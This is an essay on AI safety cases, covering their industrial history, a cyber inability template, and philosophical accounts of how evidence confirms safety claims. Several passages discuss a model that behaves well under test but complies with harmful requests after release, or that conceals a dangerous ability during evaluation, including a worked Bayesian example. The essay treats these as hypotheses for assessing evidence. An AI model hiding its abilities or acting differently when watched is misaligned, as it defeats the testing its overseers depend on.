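# Deductive entailment and probabilistic confirmation in AI safety cases

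## What a safety case is and the two ways to read one

A safety case is a document containing a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and developers of advanced AI systems have recently begun writing them too. A safety case usually informs a decision such as whether to license a reactor or release a model. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the organisation looks for faults in it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

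*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives (what "safe enough" means here), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the developer can't just present test results or list the good practices it followed. It also has to explain why the results are enough.

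It is open to dispute how much such an explanation can establish. On one reading, a good safety case is a deduction, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. On the other, it supports the conclusion, perhaps very strongly, but does not guarantee it.

### From reactors to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry came first. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament set up a licensing scheme for nuclear plants in 1959 and revised it in 1965, and with the scheme came the duty to produce a safety case, as Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) recount in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*

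The broader principle came from a planned review, in which a committee under Lord Robens recommended in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the means to the operator. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, illustrates the difference with two British factory rules. One barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device. The other required factories to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case goes with the second kind of rule, because when the regulator sets only the goal, the operator has to show that the plant meets it. The idea then spread after explosions and leaks. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people in 1974,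 the Seveso accident in Italy followed in 1976, and a European directive led Britain to require written safety reports from hazardous plants in 1984.

The offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. New regulations in 1992 required a safety case for every installation, and after 30 November 1995 no installation could legally operate unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its case. The King's Cross fire of 1987, the Clapham derailment of 1988 and the break-up of the network under privatisation led to safety cases on the railways. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February of that year.

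It is hard to say whether safety cases have made people safer. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but the risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, and the regulator acknowledged that the industry had also made its own changes after the disaster. Sujan and colleagues, who reviewed six industries, concluded that companies and regulators had adopted safety cases because making the reasoning explicit seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. They found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them, and they point out that aircraft have extremely low accident rates even though their certification does not require a safety case.

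The early nuclear safety cases were narratives. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, they began to include an explicit argument in the late 1970s, when Britain considered buying an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety-critical functions, including the shutdown system. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into a narrative, so they began to require an argument that connected the evidence to the safety goals. Reviewers in the 1990s still had to find that argument in long prose, which is partly why diagrams of claims and evidence came into use.

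AI developers and governments borrowed the method for their own reasons. Buhl and colleagues argue that regulators can hardly write adequate detailed rules for systems this new and fast-changing, and that developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme of work on safety cases in August 2024. It reasoned that models at the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe harms, so capability tests were a sufficient argument, but that more capable models might need other kinds of argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks. They criticise the result because AI safety cases mostly argue for releasing a model that already exists, whereas in older industries a safety case accompanies a system from design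 to decommissioning.

### One fragment: the cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out part of such a case in detail for the models of 2024, as a proof of concept. It is an inability argument, which means an argument that the system is safe because it lacks the capabilities the harm would require. The part near the top has four elements.

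- The top-level claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- One subclaim concerns conventional attacks: the system would not uplift attackers who use known methods, in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards in place.
- The other subclaim is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
- A sideclaim, that is, a condition for the step from the subclaims to the top-level claim, is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every kind of attack that could make the risk unacceptable.

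Rushby calls the move from the subclaims to the top-level claim a reasoning step, meaning a step from claims to a further claim. The steps at the bottom of a safety case are evidential steps, which go from observations to a claim. Goemans and colleagues support the subclaim on conventional attacks in several layers. They pick a scenario, for example that the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. They choose tasks that stand in for that ability, mostly hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string, and set a score that the system must not exceed. They then add the test results, with supporting claims that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers drew out everything the system can do.

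Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet, so for the subclaim on novel attacks the template calls for evidence that the developer monitors the system and the wider threat landscape, will revise the safety case if something new turns up, and can take the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues add two defeaters, or specific reasons the case may be wrong: harm could come faster than the monitoring can catch it, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues reasonably object that the template supports this subclaim with evidence but no argument. The evidence bears on whether the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, but the subclaim is that there is no risk of one. Even with excellent monitoring, the first such attack could succeed.

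### Guarantee or support

An argument is valid, or its premises entail its conclusion, when the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are all true. A valid argument can still have false premises. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. Non-deductive support is weaker. The premises give good reason to believe the conclusion, but it could be false even if they are all true.

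Safety engineers call this last kind of argument "inductive", by which they mean, as Rushby explains, that it strongly suggests its conclusion without proving it. The word is misleading because mathematical induction is a method of proof, and induction in science usually means inferring a general rule from a limited number of observations. The word "valid" causes similar trouble. The British Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, and Rushby finds little guidance in such standards on how to assess those qualities.

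People also disagree about which kind of argument the older industries used. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the classical safety case as typically deductive and say that AI pushes it towards induction and statistics. According to Rushby's history, however, the people who developed structured safety cases turned to inductive argument because they knew they could not prove a system safe, since no one can test every path through even a moderately large program. The two accounts are compatible if the breakdown of claims into subclaims was deductive and the step from the evidence to the lowest subclaims was inductive.

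The two subclaims of the cyber fragment do not guarantee its top-level claim, even with the sideclaim added. Goemans and colleagues treat the sideclaim as logically true, because a novel attack is by definition one that is not conventional. That rules out a third category of attack, but the premises as they stand could still all be true and the conclusion false. Lower down in the template, "uplift" means raising an attacker to the skill level of a higher tier. Suppose a model leaves every criminal as skilled as before but lets each of them run a hundred times as many phishing campaigns. No one has moved up a tier and the attacks are not novel, yet the risk may be unacceptable. A broader reading of "uplift" could close that gap, but a model that carried out a conventional attack on its own would still have no human attacker to uplift. Goemans and colleagues name both larger-scale and autonomous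 attacks as subjects for further research.

A developer can respond by adding premises, for instance that the system will not materially increase the number of attacks and will not mount any itself, until the subclaims entail the conclusion. Or the developer can leave the fragment as it is and present the subclaims as strong but incomplete support. The uncertainty about scale and autonomy remains either way, but adding premises moves it from the step between premises and conclusion to the new premises, which somebody must then support with evidence.

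If the step is valid, the person deciding on deployment can confine her questions to the premises, because any doubt about the conclusion must come from doubt about one of them. If the step only supports its conclusion, she might be fully convinced of every premise and still have to ask how likely the harm is. Buhl and colleagues seem to want elements of both readings. They say the claims should "collectively imply" that the system meets its objectives, and that the developer should state separately how confident it is in each claim.

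### Support as probability

Probability theory gives the idea of support short of a guarantee an exact form. The conditional probability of a claim H given evidence E, written P(H | E), is the probability of H on the supposition that E is true:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than zero.

The prior is the probability of H before anyone takes the evidence into account, P(H), and the posterior is its probability afterwards, P(H | E). Bayes' theorem connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

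P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. (Philosophers have several rival ways of measuring how much a piece of evidence confirms a claim.)

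In an invented example, a reviewer starts out 80 per cent confident, or at odds of 4 to 1, that a model cannot bring a non-expert up to apprentice level. The model then fails the hacking exercises. If a model without the ability would fail them 95 per cent of the time, and a model with the ability only 19 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 5. The reviewer's odds rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

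Now suppose the testers were careless with their prompts and tools, so that even a model with the ability would have failed 76 per cent of the time. The ratio drops to 1.25, the odds reach only 5 to 1, and the reviewer ends at about 83 per cent. The model failed the same exercises in both scenarios, but the failure is weaker evidence here because it would have been likely even if the claim were false. This is why Goemans and colleagues devote a whole branch of the template to whether testers drew out the model's full ability.

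A valid step is the limiting case, in which the premises entail the conclusion and so give it a probability of 1. The graded reading also allows steps whose premises give the conclusion a lower probability, and somebody then has to judge how much lower.

### A probability in the claim, and confidence in the claim

Some claims in a safety case contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with the probability that the claim is true. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective on which a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more a year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A claim that the system stays below that figure is about the system and its surroundings, and it is either true or false. Confidence is the subjective probability that such a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. For example, after weighing the case, a developer might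 be 95 per cent confident in the claim that the chance of harm is less than 1 in 1,000 a year.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and her past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, she can be 95 per cent confident in this one. That figure describes the reliability of her forecasting rather than the weather. Elsewhere they describe confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. This differs from the probability that the claim is true, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it is poor.

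The overall chance of harm depends on both numbers, and doubt about the claim can add more to it than the figure in the claim does. If the developer is 95 per cent confident that harm is less likely than 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance of harm averages 1 in 10 if that claim is false, the overall chance is up to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or just under 6 in 1,000. That is nearly six times the figure in the claim, and most of it comes from the 5 per cent of doubt. Cutting the claimed figure to 1 in 10,000 without reducing the doubt would still leave the overall chance at about 5 in 1,000.

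Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for the top-level claim of the cyber fragment because they thought nobody could yet reliably tie test results to a numerical one. They also treat each claim as true once the evidence is in, and they suggest that later work attach probabilities to the claims, which Barrett and colleagues later did for this fragment. Barrett and colleagues see a trade-off between how much a developer claims and how confident the developer can be in the claim. A developer can have more confidence in a modest claim that states a probability of harm than in a sweeping one, such as that the system poses no cyber risk. Published standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves how much confidence is enough.

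## Philosophical accounts of how evidence confirms a claim

When an AI model fails a set of hacking exercises, which counts as passing the safety test, a reviewer has to decide how much the result supports the claim that the model is safe, if at all. Philosophers of science call any such support confirmation, however weak it is, whereas in ordinary English confirming a claim means settling it. They disagree about what makes a result support a claim. Some of their disagreements matter to the reviewer, such as whether a test provides any support if it was very unlikely to give a bad result, and whether her opinion before the test should affect her verdict after it.

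### Predictions that come true

The simplest account is the hypothetico-deductive one. Evidence E confirms a claim H, relative to background assumptions K, if H and K together entail E and K alone does not. If H and K together entail that E is false, E disconfirms H. Otherwise E is neutral. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, illustrated the idea with the law that all metals expand when heated. The law, together with the fact that a piece of metal is heated, entails that the metal will expand. If it does, the observation confirms the law.

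The claim that a model cannot bring a non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice does not by itself entail anything about test scores. The developer has to add an assumption, for instance that any model able to solve a certain set of exercises could also bring a non-expert up to that level. Together, the claim and the assumption entail that the model will fail the exercises, so on the hypothetico-deductive account, a failure confirms the claim. The deduction does not depend on how hard the testers tried, so on this account a failure in a careless test confirms the claim just as well as a failure in a careful one.

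The account also deals badly with chance and with predictions about the future. If a model without the ability might occasionally guess a hidden string, the claim that the model lacks the ability makes failure very likely but does not entail it, so failure neither confirms nor disconfirms the claim. The claim that a model refuses every harmful request entails that it will refuse the next one a tester sends, so each refusal in testing confirms it. But the claim that the model will refuse the first harmful request after its release entails nothing about the tests, so no number of refusals in testing confirms it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) similarly notes that, on this account, even a million white swans do not confirm the prediction that another swan will be white.

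The best-known problem is irrelevant conjuncts. If H and K entail E, then H and K and any further statement also entail E. So if the failed exercises confirm that the model cannot help attackers, they also confirm that it cannot help attackers and gives sound medical advice. The philosopher Theo Kuipers thought one could live with this, because the medical half gets no confirmation on its own. That is fair, but a safety case then needs a rule to stop readers from accepting the conjunction and later relying on the medical half. Hempel showed that without such a rule, any observation would confirm any claim. The report that an object is a raven surely confirms that it is a raven. If evidence for a claim also confirmed every stronger claim, the report would confirm that the object is a raven and Hooke's law of springs is true. If support then passed down to whatever a confirmed claim implies,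 the report would confirm Hooke's law.

A developer can also adjust the assumptions. Pierre Duhem, writing about physics in 1906, pointed out that the hypotheses of a mature science do not conflict with observations on their own, only in company with auxiliary assumptions. If a model solves three of the exercises, its developer can keep the claim and drop the assumption that solving them takes skill, perhaps because those three solutions were in the training data. That may even be true. But logic sets no limit on the practice, because for any claim and any result consistent with it there is some assumption that makes the result confirm the claim. (The assumption "if the claim is true, this result will occur" is enough.)

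Imre Lakatos and his collaborators proposed to discount a fact as evidence for a theory if the theorist had used it to construct the theory, since the theory was then bound to get that fact right. Similarly, if a developer sets the passing score after seeing the model's scores, a pass confirms nothing, because the developer chose a threshold that the model had already met.

### A definition from logic alone

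Deductive logic uses an argument's form, regardless of its subject matter, to determine whether it is valid. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, Hempel (1945) sought criteria for confirmation that were also formal and did not depend on whether anyone found the evidence convincing. He argued that such feelings vary from person to person and are often wrong.

On his definition, roughly, an observation report confirms a hypothesis if it entails what the hypothesis would assert if only the objects in the report existed. The report also confirms whatever follows from the hypotheses it confirms directly in this way. So a log of 500 harmful requests, all refused, confirms that the model refuses every harmful request, because the log entails that the model refuses all 500. The log also confirms that the model will refuse the 501st, a result the hypothetico-deductive account could not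 provide.

While developing this definition, Hempel came across the ravens paradox. A black raven seems to confirm that all ravens are black. It also seems that whatever confirms a statement must confirm any logically equivalent one, since the two have the same content. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "whatever is not black is not a raven". A yellow cow is neither black nor a raven, so it confirms the second statement and therefore the first.

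The safety version seems to make it easy to pad a safety case. "The model refuses every harmful request" is equivalent to "every request that the model does not refuse is harmless". Every recipe request the model has answered is an instance of the second claim, so ten million ordinary conversations would count as ten million pieces of evidence for the first.

Hempel accepted the conclusion about the cow and argued that it seems paradoxical because of what people already know. If someone holds pure ice in a colourless flame and the flame does not turn yellow, this hardly seems to confirm that all sodium salts burn yellow. But everyone knew beforehand that ice contains no sodium salt, so neither outcome could have counted against the law. If the experimenter starts with an unknown substance, sees no yellow, and then finds by analysis that it contains no sodium salt, the result does count in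 the law's favour. The recipes are like the ice, because the developer already knew they were harmless. If the developer instead draws a random sample from everything the model complied with, and only then checks whether any of it was harmful, the check could have turned up a counterexample, so finding none is evidence.

Nelson Goodman found a difficulty that is harder to explain away. Call something "blite" if it is black and first examined before a certain date, or white and not examined before then. Every black raven seen so far fits both "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are blite", so by the 1945 definition it confirms both. It therefore also confirms that a raven first examined after that date will be white. This problem is a practical concern for AI models, because the log of 500 refusals also fits the hypothesis that the model refuses testers and complies with everyone else.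 By the definition, the log confirms this hypothesis too, and with it the prediction that the model will comply with the first harmful request after release. To prefer one hypothesis to the other, a reviewer needs a view about which was more plausible before the tests, and she cannot get that view from the form of the sentences.

The definition also requires the evidence and the hypothesis to share a vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement makes spots on a telescopic image neutral for Newton's law of gravitation, though astronomers rightly took such sightings as evidence for the law. A log of a model's outputs would likewise be neutral for the claim that the model has no hidden aim.

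### Two things that "supports" can mean

Rudolf Carnap used probabilities to study the logic of evidence from 1942 until his death in 1970. In the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962), he acknowledged that he had used "confirmation" in two senses. Evidence may make a claim firm, meaning that the claim is highly probable given the evidence, or it may increase the claim's firmness, meaning that the claim is more probable with the evidence than without it.

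Firmness: P(H | E) is above some threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.95.

Increase in firmness: P(H | E) > P(H).

Suppose a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The result increases the firmness of the diagnosis a hundredfold, but the patient is still 99 per cent likely not to have the disease. If confirmation means firmness, the positive test therefore confirms that the patient does not have the disease.

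"The evidence supports safety" can mean that a safety claim is probable given all the evidence, or that a particular piece of evidence makes it more probable. A reviewer might be 99 per cent confident in a safety claim until an outside team finds a minor way round the safeguards, which lowers her confidence to 96 per cent. The claim is still highly probable given everything she knows, but the new finding counts against it. The statistician I. J. Good thought that nobody should call such a finding confirmation. In the opposite case, a reviewer is nearly sure that a model is dangerous, and a good test result raises her confidence in its safety from 5 per cent to 40. The developer can truthfully report that the test supported safety, but releasing the model on the strength of that result would be reckless.

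Many plausible claims about confirmation hold in only one of its two senses: firmness, which is how probable a claim is given the evidence, and increase in firmness, which is how much the evidence raises that probability. Maher (2005) observes that a single F that is G cannot in general make it probable that all Fs are G, though it may plausibly raise the probability. Similarly, one refusal does not make it likely that a model always refuses. A decision to release the model depends on firmness, whereas the increase shows whether a particular test was worth running.

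### Measuring the increase

The plainest measure of how much E adds to H is the difference between posterior and prior:

d(H, E) = P(H | E) − P(H)

Good, who began his work on evidence among the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, preferred the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

l(H, E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure that always lies between −1 and 1:

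k(H, E) = [P(E | H) − P(E | not-H)] / [P(E | H) + P(E | not-H)]

All three measures are positive when E raises the probability of H, negative when E lowers it and zero when E makes no difference. With Good's measure, the weights of two test results can be added together if the tests are independent both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. A second test that largely repeats the first adds almost no weight. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure ranks evidence in the same order as Good's, because it equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), where r is the likelihood ratio.

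A fourth measure bears on the relation between confirmation and deduction. When E raises the probability of H, it is

z(H, E) = [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]

which is the share of the doubt about H that E removes. It reaches 1 when E entails H. Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori, whose result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, asked which measures behave like a graded form of entailment. If E entails H, then not-H entails not-E, so they required that E support H exactly as much as not-H supports not-E. If E refutes H, then H refutes E, so they required the same symmetry of evidence against a claim. Only z, and measures that rank evidence in the same order as z, meet both requirements.

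### The test oracle

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives a software example in which the final probability and the measured support differ greatly. A team writes a specification and derives from it both a program and a test oracle, the means of judging whether the program's output on each test is correct. An error in the specification may therefore cause errors in both the program and the oracle.

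In Rushby's example, the specification is 99 per cent likely to be correct. If it is correct, the program is 99 per cent likely to be correct and the oracle 95 per cent. If it isn't, those probabilities fall to 50 and 2 per cent. With a correct oracle, a correct program always passes the test and an incorrect one passes 5 per cent of the time. With an incorrect oracle, a correct program passes 50 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 30 per cent. Before testing, the probability that the program is correct is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50, or 98.51 per cent.

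Rushby put the model into a software tool for networks of interdependent probabilities and reports that a correct program passes the test with a probability of 98.53 per cent and an incorrect one with 33.07 per cent. (The printed inputs seem to give about 14 per cent for the incorrect program. The reported figures are consistent with one another, and the lesson is the same either way.) In odds, the calculation runs:

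prior odds 0.9851 / 0.0149 ≈ 66

likelihood ratio 0.9853 / 0.3307 ≈ 3

posterior odds 66 × 3 ≈ 198, a probability of about 99.49 per cent

A safety case that reported only the final confidence of 99.49 per cent would look excellent, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. The reviewer was already 98.51 per cent confident before the test, which added about one percentage point. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is only about 0.5 (Rushby gives 0.49), since an incorrect program has a one-in-three chance of passing the test. After the same pass, a reviewer who started at 50 per cent would be 75 per cent confident, and one who started at 10 per cent would be 25 per cent confident.

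After a failed test, the program is still 59.21 per cent likely to be correct. If firmness means a probability above one half, a pass and a failure both confirm that the program is correct. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected to forensic experts who reason this way, treating both a child's report of abuse and a child's denial as evidence of guilt. Confirmation as increase rules this out, because if E raises the probability of H, the absence of E must lower it.

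The oracle is the weak point, and it is hard to inspect directly. Rushby therefore adds a step in which someone assesses whether the specification is testable, and the team tests the program only if the rating is high. With this step, an incorrect program passes 13.33 per cent of the time and a correct one 99.45 per cent, and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure rises to 0.76. The program is 99.85 per cent likely to be correct after a pass and 36.33 per cent likely after a failure. The posterior after a pass rises by only about a third of a percentage point, so anyone who looked at that figure alone might conclude that the extra step was not worthwhile.

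The table sets these results beside the earlier example of the hacking exercises, with careful testers and with careless ones.

| Passed test | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny-Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises, careful testers | 80% | 95.2% | 0.15 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Hacking exercises, careless testers | 80% | 83.3% | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Rushby's program | 98.5% | 99.5% | 0.01 | 3 | 0.50 |
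| The same, specification rated testable | 98.9% | 99.85% | 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.76 |

The careless hacking test supported its claim more strongly than the software test did by the difference measure, but much less strongly by the other two. The difference is small for the software mainly because its prior was already so high that it could rise only a little. Branden Fitelson argued in 1999 that conclusions in the philosophy of science can depend on which measure an author uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that authors are sometimes unaware of this. A developer who ranks the tests in a safety case by how much each contributes, to decide where more testing would be most useful, could also get a ranking that depends on the measure without realizing it. But for a single claim and a single prior, all of these measures rank two results in the same order, because they all increase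 with the posterior.

Rushby leaves open whether a reviewer should accept a claim because its posterior probability is high or because the measured support is strong. Criminal courts have leaned towards the second policy. They want evidence that would be likely if the defendant were guilty and unlikely otherwise, and they accept some wrongful acquittals to reduce wrongful convictions. A reviewer who did the same would reject some true safety claims in order to accept fewer false ones. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) apply Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, to questions of confidence. The method uses confirmation measures to check that the weight of evidence crosses a threshold, though the check may be informal. Rushby admits that the numbers in the oracle example were "plucked from the air" and values such models mainly for showing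 a team which evidence is worth collecting.

### Where the prior comes from

Carnap hoped that logic could supply the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, sets out the method for a world of four objects and one property. For example, the objects could be four harmful requests, and the property could be that the model refuses the request. There are then 16 possible patterns of refusal. Carnap required every pattern to have a probability above zero. He also required patterns to have the same probability if they differ only in which requests the model refuses, not in how many. This groups the 16 patterns into five classes, one for each number of refusals from zero to four.

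At least two different assignments of probability meet these conditions. If all 16 patterns are equally probable, then after three refusals the probability of a fourth is still one half, and the reviewer has learned nothing from the tests. If instead the five classes are equally probable, and each class divides its share evenly among its patterns, four refusals have a probability of 1/5, and three refusals followed by a lapse have a probability of 1/20. After three refusals, a fourth is then four times as likely as a lapse, so its probability is 80 per cent. Carnap chose a single measure in an appendix to the book, but many philosophers think the difficulties of a purely logical prior cannot be overcome.

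Another problem is that when the number of cases is infinite, Carnap's method can give a universal law a probability of zero, which no finite amount of evidence can raise. Even with finitely many cases, if the class-based assignment is extended to larger numbers, 999 refusals in a row make the next refusal 99.9 per cent probable but an unbroken run of a million further refusals only about 0.1 per cent probable. Carnap responded by considering the confirmation of the next instance instead of the law. A developer can similarly claim safety over a stated number of uses, but this approach is not available for a claim that the model will never do harm.

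Many Bayesians now let each person start from any prior that obeys the rules of probability. A developer who starts out 98 per cent confident that a model is safe and a regulator who starts at 50 per cent may then agree about every likelihood and still disagree about whether to release the model, without either being irrational. This is called the problem of priors, and it is worse when one party profits from a high prior.

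Evidence that is already known raises a related problem. If a reviewer is certain of E, then P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) = P(H), so E cannot confirm anything for her. Yet physicists took general relativity to be supported by an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. One common solution is to ask how confident she would have been in H if she had not known E. A reviewer usually receives a safety case with the test results already in it, so her prior is often a reconstruction of this kind, and she can easily reconstruct one that suits her conclusion.

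### Severe tests

Karl Popper's account, which dates from 1934, needs no prior. A hypothesis is what he called corroborated when a prediction made from it in advance could well have failed but did not. Sprenger (2011) places the hypothetico-deductive account close to Popper's and far from the Bayesian ones. Popper's requirement means that some passed tests don't count as corroboration. For example, if developers train a model on a request and then predict that it will refuse that same request, the prediction has no real risk of failing.

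On the philosopher Deborah Mayo's statistical account, a result that fits a claim is good evidence for it only if the result would probably have fit the claim less well had the claim been false. Mayo calls a test that meets this condition severe. This probability is a relative frequency over real or hypothetical repetitions of the test, so it is a property of the test rather than a degree of belief.

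In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the requirement is that P(pass | claim false) be low. That is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, so Bayesians and Mayo often agree about which tests are good. The careful hacking test would catch a capable model 81 per cent of the time and the careless one only 24 per cent. The software test would catch an incorrect program 67 per cent of the time, or 87 per cent once someone has rated the specification testable. Bayesians can also account for Popper's liking for risky predictions. If a claim, together with the background assumptions, entails that the model will pass, then P(pass | H) = 1 and Bayes' theorem reduces to

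P(H | pass) = P(H) / P(pass)

so the less anyone expected a pass, the more it raises the probability of the claim.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the severe-testing view to AI, treating safety claims as conjectures that have to survive attempts to refute them. On this view, a benchmark score of 99.9 per cent matters less than the 0.1 per cent of cases that the model got wrong. Navaie also warns that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception.

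An example with invented numbers helps to judge that warning. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. She assigns an 18 per cent probability to the model having the ability and showing it under test, and 2 per cent to its having the ability and concealing it. A model without the ability passes 95 per cent of the time, a model that shows its ability passes 5 per cent of the time, and a concealing model always passes. After a pass, her confidence that the model lacks the ability rises to about 96 per cent. The probability of concealment also rises, to about 2.5 per cent, while the probability that the model has the ability and shows it falls to about 1 per cent. So Navaie is right that a pass can be evidence of deception, though in this case it is also evidence of safety. One result can support several incompatible hypotheses. For example, when antibiotics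 fail to cure an infection, that supports each of several viral diagnoses, even though at most one may be correct.

A reviewer who followed Mayo would instead consider the test severe only against an ability that the model shows, because a model that conceals the ability would pass every time. She would accept that the model has no unconcealed ability, but would want another test for a concealed one. The Bayesian reviewer can combine the two possibilities to calculate the probability of a pass if the claim is false, which is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 14.5 per cent. But the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reflect her own opinion about how rare concealment is. Priors can therefore enter the likelihood ratio as well, whenever a claim can be false in more than one way.

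Bayesians and defenders of severe testing also disagree about what to do after a model passes a severe test. Suppose only one in 20 models of some kind is safe, and a test passes 95 per cent of the safe ones and 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. A model that passes is then as likely to be unsafe as safe, because 0.05 × 0.95 equals 0.95 × 0.05. A Bayesian would not release it, even though the test was severe enough to catch an unsafe model 19 times out of 20. A defender of severe testing can fairly answer that nobody knows what proportion of a new kind of AI model is safe, and that an invented figure makes the result look more exact than it is. But that answer doesn't help when there is strong reason to expect that most models of the kind are unsafe.

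Larry Laudan raised a different objection, that the approach breaks scientific reasoning up into separate experiments. Statistical control of error works best where experimenters can control the conditions and list the alternatives, and it is much less clear how it applies to broad theories. Mayo has defended the approach against this objection. The objection applies directly to safety cases, because a safety case's top-level claim rests on many lower claims and no single experiment tests it. Whoever decides on release also needs a probability for the top-level claim, and no record of severe tests provides one without a prior.

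## The case for making every reasoning step deductive

The philosophical accounts of confirmation mostly concern a single claim and the evidence for it. In a safety case, claims that rest on evidence also support further claims, and it is less clear what support should mean there. In 2015 Rushby proposed using probability for the evidential steps and deductive logic for the reasoning steps. Under this proposal, reviewers weigh the evidence for each of the lowest claims and accept the claim as a "settled fact" if the weight passes a threshold. The claim then serves as a premise, and every step above it must be deductively valid.

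### Valid steps from uncertain premises

Even if every reasoning step is deductive, the top-level claim is not certain. Rushby calls the overall argument inductive because the evidential steps leave room for doubt. The deductive steps are meant to confine all the doubt to those evidential steps. Suppose reviewers require 90 per cent confidence to accept a claim and, after the hacking exercises, are 95 per cent confident that a model cannot bring a non-expert up to apprentice level. They accept the claim and reason from it as though it were true. If it is false, the top-level claim loses its support, even if every reasoning step is valid.

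Evidence and subclaims also combine differently. Several pieces of evidence can add up, so a weak test may do little harm alongside a thorough code review. But a claim that rests on subclaims counts as established only if every subclaim is true. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a small case for a program's correctness. Test results and an account of how the engineers chose the tests jointly support the subclaim that the testing was adequate. Version records support another subclaim, that the tested program is the one in use. If the records are wrong, more testing will not help. The same problem arises when an AI developer keeps training a model after its safety tests.

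A threshold for accepting claims can apply to a claim's probability or to how much the evidence raises that probability, and the difference matters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use the example of a playing card. Learning that the card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. If it is the ace of hearts, it must be red, but learning that it is an ace leaves the probability of red at one half. So if reviewers accepted every claim whose probability the evidence had greatly raised, valid steps could lead them to a conclusion that the evidence does not support at all. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require evidence for each part of a claim, here for "hearts" as well as "ace". For a single premise, a threshold on the claim's probability also avoids this problem, since whatever the claim entails is at least as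 probable as the claim.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) developed the proposal into a full method, in which reasoning steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". While a case is unfinished, the developer can attach a sideclaim reading "something missing here" to a step that does not yet work. No evidence supports this sideclaim, so it stays visible as unfinished work. If the gap never closes, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) tells the developer to flag the step as inductive and take special care over it.

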